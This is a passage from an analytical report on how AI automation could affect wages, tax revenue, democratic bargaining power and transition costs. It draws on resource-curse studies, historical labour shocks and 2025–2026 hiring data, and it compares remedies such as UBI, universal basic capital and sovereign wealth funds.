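Other researchers doubt that the curse exists. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the usual method of comparing different countries at the same time, since Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy.

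Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Their explanation is that in the 1970s governments in developing countries took over oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. Ross was defending his own earlier work, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that AI's political effects may depend on its share of government revenue rather than its share of the economy.

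*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports that researchers still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a curse when they did not account for countries' existing democratic institutions. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) found that politics in Guyana, which recently became a major oil producer, had not changed in the way the theory predicts. This is early evidence, since the boom is only a few years old.

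#### Norway and other democracies

The leading AI companies are mostly in the US, so oil's effect on existing democracies is more relevant than its effect on autocracies. Some of the studies in Ross's review found that oil made democracies more stable, others found no such benefit, and others still found that the effect depended on how rich the country was and how strong its institutions were.

Norway is the best-known success. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good government let Norway escape the curse, but doubt that many countries could copy it. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a legal system that worked well.

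Something similar is true of several rich democracies today, so Norway's example is more encouraging for them than for most of the world. But Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. Norwegians still pay most of the rest, do most of the work and serve in the army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it still needs its people, but no country has yet shown that a democracy would do so once it no longer needed them.

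AI could also weaken people's position more than oil does. Drago and Laine note that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, whereas AI keeps improving. AI might also replace soldiers and tax inspectors, which oil cannot do. However, the oil states that treat their people worst were mostly poor and undemocratic before the oil money arrived. The evidence gives good reason to fear that AI would entrench existing autocracies, but much weaker reason to expect rich democracies to stop sharing.

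### Would support for people who do not work last?

Rich countries already support many people whose labour employers do not value highly, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho take this as evidence that pessimists may be too fatalistic, because no law of nature prevents such transfers from continuing indefinitely.

They also explain how transfers could last without much generosity. Suppose each of the ten owner households in the 100-household country pays $180,000 a year to support the others. If one stops paying, the other nine fund courts and inspectors that fine it $1 million, so paying is cheaper than refusing. Each of the nine keeps funding the courts because it would face the same penalty if it stopped. This arrangement can last even if the owners don't need the recipients' work or care about them.

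This arrangement protects the payments if one owner cheats, but not if all ten agree to stop paying. Each would then save $180,000, and nobody would impose the fine. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who cooperate only with other owners who make an annual gift to the public, and they recognise that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end the gifts. They therefore understand why people want a stronger guarantee, and they rank the main remedies by how much control over capital each gives citizens.

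#### Whether pensioners are a good comparison

Pensioners may be a poor guide to the future because they vote, have working relatives and once worked themselves. Some of these differences suggest that people in the future would be treated better than pensioners are now, while others suggest they would be treated worse.

Pensions depend heavily on support from retirees' working relatives. A nurse who votes to abolish pensions may have to support her own parents, and she will eventually be old herself. Pensions therefore have the backing of millions of people whose work the economy needs. After full automation, no such group would exist. The owners of the automated systems might care about their own relatives, but they would not expect to need the payments themselves.

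For a generation, past work would help people who lose their jobs to AI make a case for support. A 50-year-old accountant could say, as a pensioner can, that she has paid taxes for decades. Her grandchildren may never have a job, in which case they couldn't make that claim. But rich countries also support people who have been unable to work since birth, so a history of work isn't essential.

Votes would protect people who lose their jobs even more than they protect pensioners, because the jobless could be a majority of the electorate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, relies on this protection, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that voters who feel shut out of a booming economy may even be furious enough to prevent the boom altogether.

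But an election only matters if the loser leaves office. To stay after losing, a president normally needs soldiers, police and officials who will keep obeying. If AI systems do those jobs and answer to the president personally, even a 90% majority may not be enough to remove the president. Trammell and Ho's comparison is therefore fairly convincing for a democracy in which people still control the security forces, but much less so for one in which they don't.

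#### Whether rivalry would force countries to stop sharing

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a country that taxed AI companies to pay for a UBI could fall behind its rivals. They argue that states have to adopt whatever structures keep them competitive, even ones that make people worse off.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much sharing costs. Suppose two countries each have the economy of the 100-household country after AI, invest half their output and grow by 20% a year. One of them then moves 3.6% of its output each year from investment to payments that restore the 90 households' old income. If growth falls in proportion to investment, that country's growth drops to about 18.6% a year, and after 20 years its rival's economy is 27% larger. If the payments only keep their original purchasing power instead of growing with output, the gap stays below 10%.

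A gap of 27% could matter in an arms race, but it would not force most countries to abandon their citizens. The owners could also avoid the gap by paying out of their consumption rather than their investment. Competition is therefore a better argument against very generous sharing than against a basic guarantee.

### Would the elite lose power too?

Tom Davidson accepts much of the argument for gradual disempowerment, but not its conclusion that humans in general would lose power. In rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if wages disappear, the income goes to capital owners, and that if AI systems earned wages, people could tax them. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would lose control unless AI were misaligned. His reasons are that there are only dozens of these leaders, and that truthful AI advisers would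 warn them of the danger and help them coordinate.

Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few humans. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also objects that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

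In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit answers the objections by comparing many of them to a shell game, in which the problem keeps moving to a place where nobody is looking. An economist says that the state will regulate the economy, and a political scientist says that culture will restrain the state. Each reply is reasonable by itself. But the economy, the state and culture are all coming to rely less on people at the same time, so each time the problem moves, the system left to keep people in power comes under more strain.

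The answer is strongest where Davidson relies on property and taxes. Both depend on the state, and someone who loses their savings but can still work is far better off than someone who lives entirely on dividends. Formal control can also outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although he has no say over how the government spends them. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so they are a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed.

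The answer is weaker on the small elite. It does not explain why a few dozen well-informed people would fail to protect themselves, so Davidson's criticism remains reasonable there. But this dispute matters less for distributional risk than for the risk of losing control to AI, because most people would lose their influence in both Davidson's version and Kulveit's. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing when most people lose power and the owners and controllers of AI keep it, and he notes that this could happen without anyone deliberately seizing power.

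Davidson also suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and to use better AI against it. That is sensible if people keep the power to act, but if their bargaining power shrinks along with their wages, the best time to secure their income is before the problem is obvious. *Position* argues on these grounds that governments should pass its proposed tax while they still have a reason to care about citizens.

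### Signs to watch

#### Where tax revenue comes from

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia, by comparison, gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If corporate taxes, mostly from AI companies, rose from a tenth of revenue to half, a government would depend much less on its citizens' work.

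This sign is ambiguous, because a government that taxed AI profits heavily to support everyone would have the same mix of revenue. An assessor should also look at spending. If spending per person on health, schools and income support rises with revenue from AI, the country resembles Norway. If that spending falls while revenue grows, the country is moving towards Equatorial Guinea.

#### Whether the law protects transfers

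An assessor can judge how secure a payment is by checking whether people can claim it in court, who can change it, how large a majority they need, and whether it rises with output or only with prices. If the economy grows fivefold, a $20,000 payment that rises only with prices will still buy the same things, but it will be a fifth as large relative to average income.

Legal protection is weaker where courts cannot enforce their rulings against the government. Past behaviour is a useful check, because people have little reason to rely on a constitutional guarantee from a government that has repeatedly ignored its courts or cut support for groups with few votes.

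#### Who controls computing power and force

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and AI's role in the courts, policymaking and security forces. They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, which would be a weak sign because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. A more informative sign would be whether elections still change what governments do, especially when the change costs AI's owners money.

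The main question about computing power is how many independent people or organisations could refuse to let a leader use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only they can activate or lease to others. Citizens could then withhold their portions, somewhat like workers going on strike. But the keys would give people little leverage if a government could build data centres that did not need them.

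To assess the security forces, an assessor can ask how many people would have to obey an illegal order for it to be carried out. If that number falls from thousands of soldiers to a handful of officials with access to an AI system, that is a more serious warning than a change in tax revenue, because voters can reverse a cut in their income at the next election as long as the government still has to leave office when it loses.

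## Measuring the harm of the transition years

A country can become much richer, share the gains widely and still leave behind many of the people who lived through the change. Suppose a 45-year-old bookkeeper who earns $60,000 a year loses her job to AI and can only find work that pays $45,000. By the time she retires at 65, she has lost $300,000. If the typical income doubles after that, it is too late for her. Someone who compared only incomes before and after the transition would call it a success. An assessor therefore also has to estimate how many people lose income, how much less they earn each year than they would have without AI, and how long the losses last.

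### Why speed matters

In a hypothetical country of 100 workers, AI eliminates 40 jobs and creates 40 new ones that pay just as well. Anyone who loses a job needs a one-year course before starting a new job, and the colleges can admit only four people a year. The table compares a slow transition with a fast one.

| | 40 jobs go over 20 years | 40 jobs go over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each year | 2 | 10 |
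| Most people out of work at once | 2 | 28 |
| Longest wait for a course | None | Six years |
| Total working years lost | 40 | 160 |

Both paths end with everyone back in equally good work, but people on the fast path lose four times as many working years. Speed makes no difference to the total below four job losses a year. Above that, people lose their jobs faster than the colleges can admit them, and the queue grows until the job losses stop.

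The example is optimistic because it assumes the new jobs are ready as soon as people have trained for them. Somebody first has to found the new companies, find customers and work out which skills they need. Moving to where the jobs are is also slow, especially for a family selling a house in a town where many others are selling. A 58-year-old may reasonably decide that a three-year course is not worth taking. Even in Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation", wages only start to recover in about year nine.

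### What earlier transitions cost

#### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is the best-known case of growth that took decades to reach workers. *Engels' Pause* (Allen 2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what workers' pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the 120 years, output per worker rose by about 177% and real wages by about 150%. Workers had recovered most of the lost ground by 1900, but few people who were working in 1780 lived to see any of the recovery.

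Allen's explanation resembles the race between automation and capital in Korinek and Suh's model. The new technology needed a lot of capital, and most savings came from profits. Profits took a growing share of income until owners had built enough factories and machines for wages to rise with output.

Economic historians dispute the wage figures because few records show what workers earned over a whole year or what they paid for food and rent. Charles Feinstein, whose work Allen drew on, concluded in 1998 that the typical working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark used builders' wages and different prices, and found considerably faster growth. In *Unreal Wages?* (2019), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf studied men on annual contracts, so they did not have to guess how many days people worked. They argued that earlier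 series underestimated the length of the industrial working year, and therefore workers' incomes. If they are right, the pause in incomes was milder than Allen thought, but people worked longer to earn the difference.

Allen's figures reflect more than the harm done by technology, because Britain was at war with France for much of the period and England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840. The figures do show that wages can stay nearly flat for two generations while an economy grows.

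Some people also lost much more than the averages show. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, and power looms eventually made their skill worthless. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial towns dropped from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, so people who moved there for better wages also faced a greater risk of dying young.

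#### The China shock

The "China shock" is the surge in Chinese exports that followed the country's opening to trade. It gives better evidence because statisticians were by then tracking individual places and workers. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the US from 1990 to 2007. Only some of these areas made goods that China had begun to export, such as furniture. Changes in American demand could also affect imports, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment to Chinese competition. A later estimate they made with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price put the total loss at 2 million to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 2% of American employment.

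Few people moved to other industries or other towns, although economists had expected them to. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues followed workers until 2019 and found that employment in the affected places had more than recovered. But the new jobs were mostly in services such as health care and retail, and went largely to immigrants and to people who had been children when the factories closed. Many of the original factory workers stayed where they were and never fully recovered their earnings. Measuring only local employment in 2019 would have missed this lasting harm.

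The method is biased towards pessimism because it compares places with one another and so misses benefits that reach all of them, such as cheaper goods. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) included those benefits in a model of the whole economy. They estimated that Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 US manufacturing jobs but made Americans better off by about 0.2% on average. The average can rise despite large losses for a few people if almost everyone else gains a little.

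#### What losing a job costs

Studies of mass layoffs measure how much each worker loses. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) studied Pennsylvanians who had worked for the same firm for at least six years before being laid off when it got into difficulty. Several years later, these workers were earning about 25% less than if they had kept their jobs. Most had found work, but their new employers did not pay for skills that had been useful only at the old firm.

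Laid-off workers lose more when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that American men with at least three years in their jobs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their remaining careers if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. Losses also depend on a country's institutions. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues (2023) compared seven European datasets and found that losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were three times as high as in Denmark and Sweden.

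As a rough calculation from these estimates, if a tenth of a country's workers lose their jobs and each loses 1.4 years' earnings, the total loss is 14% of one year's national wage bill, or 28% if each loses 2.8 years' earnings. Spread over 20 years, the higher figure is about 1.4% of wages a year, so a growing country could afford to compensate everyone. Without compensation, however, each of those workers would lose nearly three years' pay at the higher estimate. The calculation probably overstates the average loss, because people who have been in a job for only a few months have less to lose.

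Young people can also lose income without being laid off. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, as graduates moved to better employers. If AI permanently removes the jobs in which people learn a profession, graduates may be unable to recover this way.

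#### Health, voting and unrest

Income figures leave out some of the most serious harm. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvania layoffs to death records. In the year after losing their jobs, men with long service were 50% to 100% more likely to die than similar men who kept theirs. The difference shrank over time but persisted, which implied that a man laid off at 40 would die one to one and a half years earlier. Pierce and Schott (2020) found that drug overdose deaths rose more in the US counties most exposed to Chinese competition.

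The China shock also affected elections. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) found that districts facing more import competition became more polarised and shifted towards Republicans in presidential elections. This could matter to people who were never at risk of losing their jobs, because a government elected out of anger over job losses also sets policy on other issues.

Labour-saving machines have also led to violence. In England's "Captain Swing" riots of 1830, farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) found that riots were roughly twice as common in parishes with threshing machines as in those without. The link was weaker near manufacturing towns, where labourers had less to lose from the machines because they could find other work.

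Unrest is a harm in itself, but it can also help people win a share of the gains. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that the Swing riots helped reformers win seats in the 1831 election, which led Parliament to extend the vote the following year. An assessor should not assume that unrest always makes the outcome worse for most people.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

When Chinese imports hurt factory towns, offices and hospitals were still hiring. AI affects office work in nearly every city, so fewer places will depend on a single failing employer, but people may have fewer safe occupations to move into. A bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal could lose that job to the next model, and manual work will be safer only until robots improve.

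Some differences make AI look less harmful. Office workers tend to have more savings and education than furniture makers did, and to live near more employers. AI may also make it easier to learn a new skill. British output per worker grew by only about 0.6% a year during Engels' pause, so there was much less to share than there would be if AI made an economy grow by 10% a year.

Layoff studies may underestimate the harm from a fast transition, because they compare people who lost their jobs with similar people who kept them. When AI affects a whole occupation, those who keep their jobs may also lose pay, and the comparison does not count that loss.

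The automation of telephone exchanges is a closer parallel, because a machine took over nearly all of one occupation. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) studied American cities where AT&T replaced its operators between 1920 and 1940. A decade later, women who had been operators were more likely to have worse-paid jobs or no job. But young women who would once have become operators found work as secretaries or waitresses, and their employment did not fall. So far, AI appears to be having the opposite effect, with experienced workers keeping their jobs while young people struggle to get hired.

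### What the data for 2025 and 2026 show

#### American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and compares employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

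Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs.

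Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young people's total employment fell by only 2%. The gap comes from weaker hiring rather than layoffs, since young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment has held steady or grown where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

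Base pay has not adjusted in the same way, so these data do not yet support Restrepo's prediction that the cost of computing will cap wages. But salaries are slow to fall, whereas freelancers renegotiate their pay with every job. Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that the freelancers most exposed to AI lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and image generators, even if they had a strong record with past clients.

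The ADP sample is large, but it has a higher share of big firms and AI-exposed jobs than the US as a whole. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, which the researchers filled in where they could from the same person's other records. The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it misses jobs at new companies. The gap is smaller in national surveys, although government records show a similar pattern by age and industry.

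#### Explanations other than AI

American interest rates began to rise in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google responded to the first version of the Stanford study by blaming interest rates for the fall in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to rates. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, the same as without the adjustment. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

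Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports on research suggesting that employers have less reason to hire young people when staff work from home. Adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only from 18 points to 15. A slump in the technology industry does not explain the result either, because the result persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

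Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. But AI is good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts against a glut of graduates being the full explanation.

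Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly its earlier balance, and the later decline took exposed occupations below that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of it, because the decline is concentrated in automated work and among young workers, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

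#### France

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France, where job protection is much stronger. The study combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen 28% from their November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the most exposed group, which includes translators and journalists.

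Fewer young people are leaving these jobs too. Departures from permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. This explains how hiring can drop steeply while employment barely changes. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, of whom 300 leave and are replaced each year. If hires fall by 28% to 216 and departures fall by 23% to 231, the occupation loses only 15 workers in a year, or 1.5%, even though 84 fewer young people find a permanent job there.

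Fewer departures could also be causing the fall in hiring, since a firm has fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave. People may be staying in their jobs because the economy is weak, or because they fear that AI has made other jobs scarce. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms, so for now the evidence from France points to fewer openings for newcomers rather than a shrinking workforce.

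#### Canada and Sweden

Canadian evidence suggests AI played a smaller role. A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reported that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That is a good reason to look for a cause common to jobs with high and low exposure, though it does not rule out a smaller additional effect from AI.

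An earlier Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette warned that they could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the US. Some of the trends they found had begun before generative AI was widely available. The Bank of Canada likewise traces the growing risk of unemployment in highly exposed jobs to 2019, and attributes it to difficulty finding work rather than to layoffs.

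The harm to young Canadians is serious, whatever the cause. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. Young people who have been out of work for a long time can now wait almost a year for a job, more than twice as long as in 2023.

In Sweden, both explanations seem to hold. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that the overall decline in job advertisements mainly reflects a weaker economy, but that within AI-related fields, young people are losing ground while employment among older workers rises. A weak economy can explain the drop in openings without explaining this difference between age groups.

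#### What firms report

AI use has so far spread faster than its effects. A Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Only 31% of the users, or about a fifth of all firms of that size, had seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle to using it more, named by 38% of firms, was a lack of things to use it for.

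The firms' expectations are more worrying than their results. Genre and Parpais report that the firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right, the savings will go to profits or to the staff who remain, and customers will have little extra to spend on other people's work. But these are expectations rather than plans, and competition may force prices down.

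Surveys of firms that adopt AI miss layoffs at competing firms and hires that the adopters would otherwise have made. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI, though employment fell where they used it for administrative work. In Canada, almost 90% of adopters report no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, which cites Statistics Canada. But a firm that takes customers from a rival can grow while the rival lays people off, and a firm that would otherwise have hired five graduates can truthfully report no change.

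The payroll data end in June 2026 and the French hiring data in March, so neither reflects anything AI companies have released since. Models are improving so quickly that a reassuring result can be out of date by the time it is published.

### Indicators to watch

No single statistic can show that the transition is going badly, but the following ones would probably move early.

| Indicator | What would show a growing risk | How it can mislead |
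|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young people | It keeps falling in exposed jobs while recovering in others | It can fall without any drop in total employment, because fewer people are leaving or because the economy is weak |
| Layoffs of experienced workers | They rise in exposed occupations while those firms' output grows | Firms can shrink by not replacing leavers, or blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway |
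| Pay after changing jobs | People leaving exposed occupations accept ever larger pay cuts | Those who find no job at all drop out of the figures |
| Time spent out of work | Spells lengthen even though employers have vacancies | The average can fall when discouraged people stop looking |
| Labour share | It falls quickly while median pay stagnates | It can also fall while most people's pay rises |
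| Firms' use of AI | More firms report productivity gains and smaller workforces | A firm that has merely tried a chatbot may count as a user |

Average pay within an occupation can be a misleading measure of harm because it rises when lower-paid workers leave. Suppose a law firm employs five juniors at $50,000 and five seniors at $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If the firm stops replacing juniors and three of them leave, the average rises to about $86,000, although nobody has had a raise. Any average that covers only people who still have jobs has the same problem.

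The most convincing evidence would come from records that follow the same people for years, including those who never get hired. If experienced workers in several occupations exposed to AI started losing their jobs in a growing economy, and were still earning much less two or three years later, interest rates would be a poor explanation. But many of them would have suffered much of the loss by then, so a government that waits for this evidence before preparing support will miss the period when they need it most.

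## Comparing ways to share the gains

The cost of sharing depends mostly on the goal. Suppose a country's output grows from 100 to 500 while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%. Wages drop from 60 to 50, and income from capital rises from 40 to 450. The table shows how much the owners of capital would have to hand over, assuming the people who live on wages own no capital.

| Goal | Transfer | Share of capital income |
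|---|---|---|
| Restore wage earners' old income | 10 | 2% |
| Match what they would have earned without AI, after 20 years of 1.3% growth | 28 | 6% |
| Restore their old share of total income | 250 | 56% |

If wage earners owned a tenth of all capital, they would receive 45 from it and have a total income of 95, compared with 64 before AI. They would need no transfer to get their old income back, but restoring their old share of total income would still take 56% of the other owners' income.

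The larger goal could also reduce investment. If the owners invest half the country's output, they have 200 left to consume, so they could pay 10 or 28 by consuming slightly less. They could not pay 250 without cutting investment, even if they consumed nothing, so the country would invest less unless the recipients saved part of the money.

Many taxes could raise enough for the two smaller goals. For those goals, the remedies differ more in how reliably the money would arrive and who would control the capital that earns it.

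### What people would own and control

Trammell and Ho compare UBI and sovereign wealth funds with two other remedies. Universal basic services give everyone free essentials, including food and housing, which even the Nordic welfare states do not provide for all. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each person assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund.

Trammell and Ho compare the remedies by how much control over capital each gives citizens. People who receive a UBI can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A state with a wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder. Under UBC, citizens vote their own shares directly. Trammell and Ho do not rank basic services, but people who receive them own no capital either, so they have about as much control as people with a UBI.

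The table applies the test to a government that wants to stop the payments.

| Remedy | What people receive | Their say over capital | What the government would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Cash | Votes in elections | Cut the payment in a budget |
| Basic services | Homes, food, care | Votes in elections | Cut spending or let quality slip |
| Wealth fund | Cash or services | Votes in elections, plus the state's votes as a shareholder | Spend the dividends on something else |
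| UBC | Shares and their dividends | Their own votes as shareholders | Confiscate property from every citizen, or tax it away |

UBC is the hardest to cancel and gives people more formal control, but that may not give them more influence. Millions of people with a few shares each rarely act together, whereas a fund with a large stake can put its own people on a company's board. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund might therefore give citizens more control than UBC in some ways. They also describe an extreme version of UBC in which people could switch off the machines they own.

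If owning capital makes people more secure, the state could give them capital directly or give them cash to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might choose capital. People might save too little of the cash, particularly if they are used to relying on a wage. Widespread ownership also protects everyone else by stopping a few owners from gaining too much political power. And a large public investor can make investments that are closed to small savers. But some people need other things more than shares, such as dental care, and cash lets them decide for themselves.

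A UBC scheme would also have to stop people from selling their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who went on to own much of the economy. But a ban on sales would leave people with only the dividends, and at a return of 5%, a person needs $400,000 in shares to receive $20,000 a year. For 340 million Americans that comes to $136 trillion, which is most of what American households own today. UBC could therefore replace wages only after AI had made capital far more valuable.

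Basic services have an advantage over cash when something essential is scarce. If everyone in a city with no room for new homes receives an extra $500 a month, landlords can raise rents and keep much of it. A public flat at a fixed rent protects its tenant from this. But the state then decides where people live, and those who need something it does not provide get nothing.

### What Alaska and Norway show

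Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed wealth fund since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, so the 2025 dividend was less than 1% of the fund's value per resident.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Since 2018 the fund's earnings have also paid for much of the state government. Alaskans still benefit from that spending, but families that count on the cheque can't know how large it will be. Still, the dividend has survived for more than 40 years under governors of both parties, a better record than any UBI has.

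Norway spends its fund's returns on public services instead. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, values the fund at more than $390,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend about 3% of it each year, or nearly $12,000 per citizen.

Both places had public oil revenue to save, whereas AI companies belong to private shareholders. The US government also runs a deficit, and Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right have warned that a US fund would mean more borrowing. If the government borrows $1 trillion at 4% and earns 7% on shares, it gains $30 billion a year, but a 20% fall in the market costs it $200 billion. A government can avoid borrowing by taking shares from companies as a tax, but then the companies' owners bear the cost.

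### What a cash trial can show

The best American evidence on regular cash payments comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. From 2020 to 2023 it paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced employment by two percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Not counting the payments, recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, an eighth of the $12,000 a year they received. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

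The trial is good evidence that most people keep working when they receive a modest income for a few years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) likewise reports that experiments have generally found limited harm to employment, along with better well-being and income security. It adds that no country has permanently introduced a UBI.

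But a trial with 1,000 recipients cannot show what would happen if everyone received the money. It was too small to raise rents or prices, and nobody had to pay a new tax to fund it. Paying $12,000 a year to all 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion before taxes recovered any of it. The recipients also knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason not to give up their careers.

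Alaska's dividend fills part of this gap because it goes to everyone and has no end date. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that it had no clear effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. But the dividend is only $1,000 or $2,000 a year, which is far too little to live on.

None of this evidence covers a society in which most people cannot find work. In such a society, it would matter less if people worked less, because machines could do the work, but losing the payment would harm people far more.

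### Where the money comes from as wages shrink

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. In the opening example, a 30% tax on wages raises 18 before AI and 15 afterwards, so revenue falls from 18% of output to 3% just as more people need the government's help.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes could take over.

| Stage | Taxes on wages | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
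|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main source | Supporting | Supporting |
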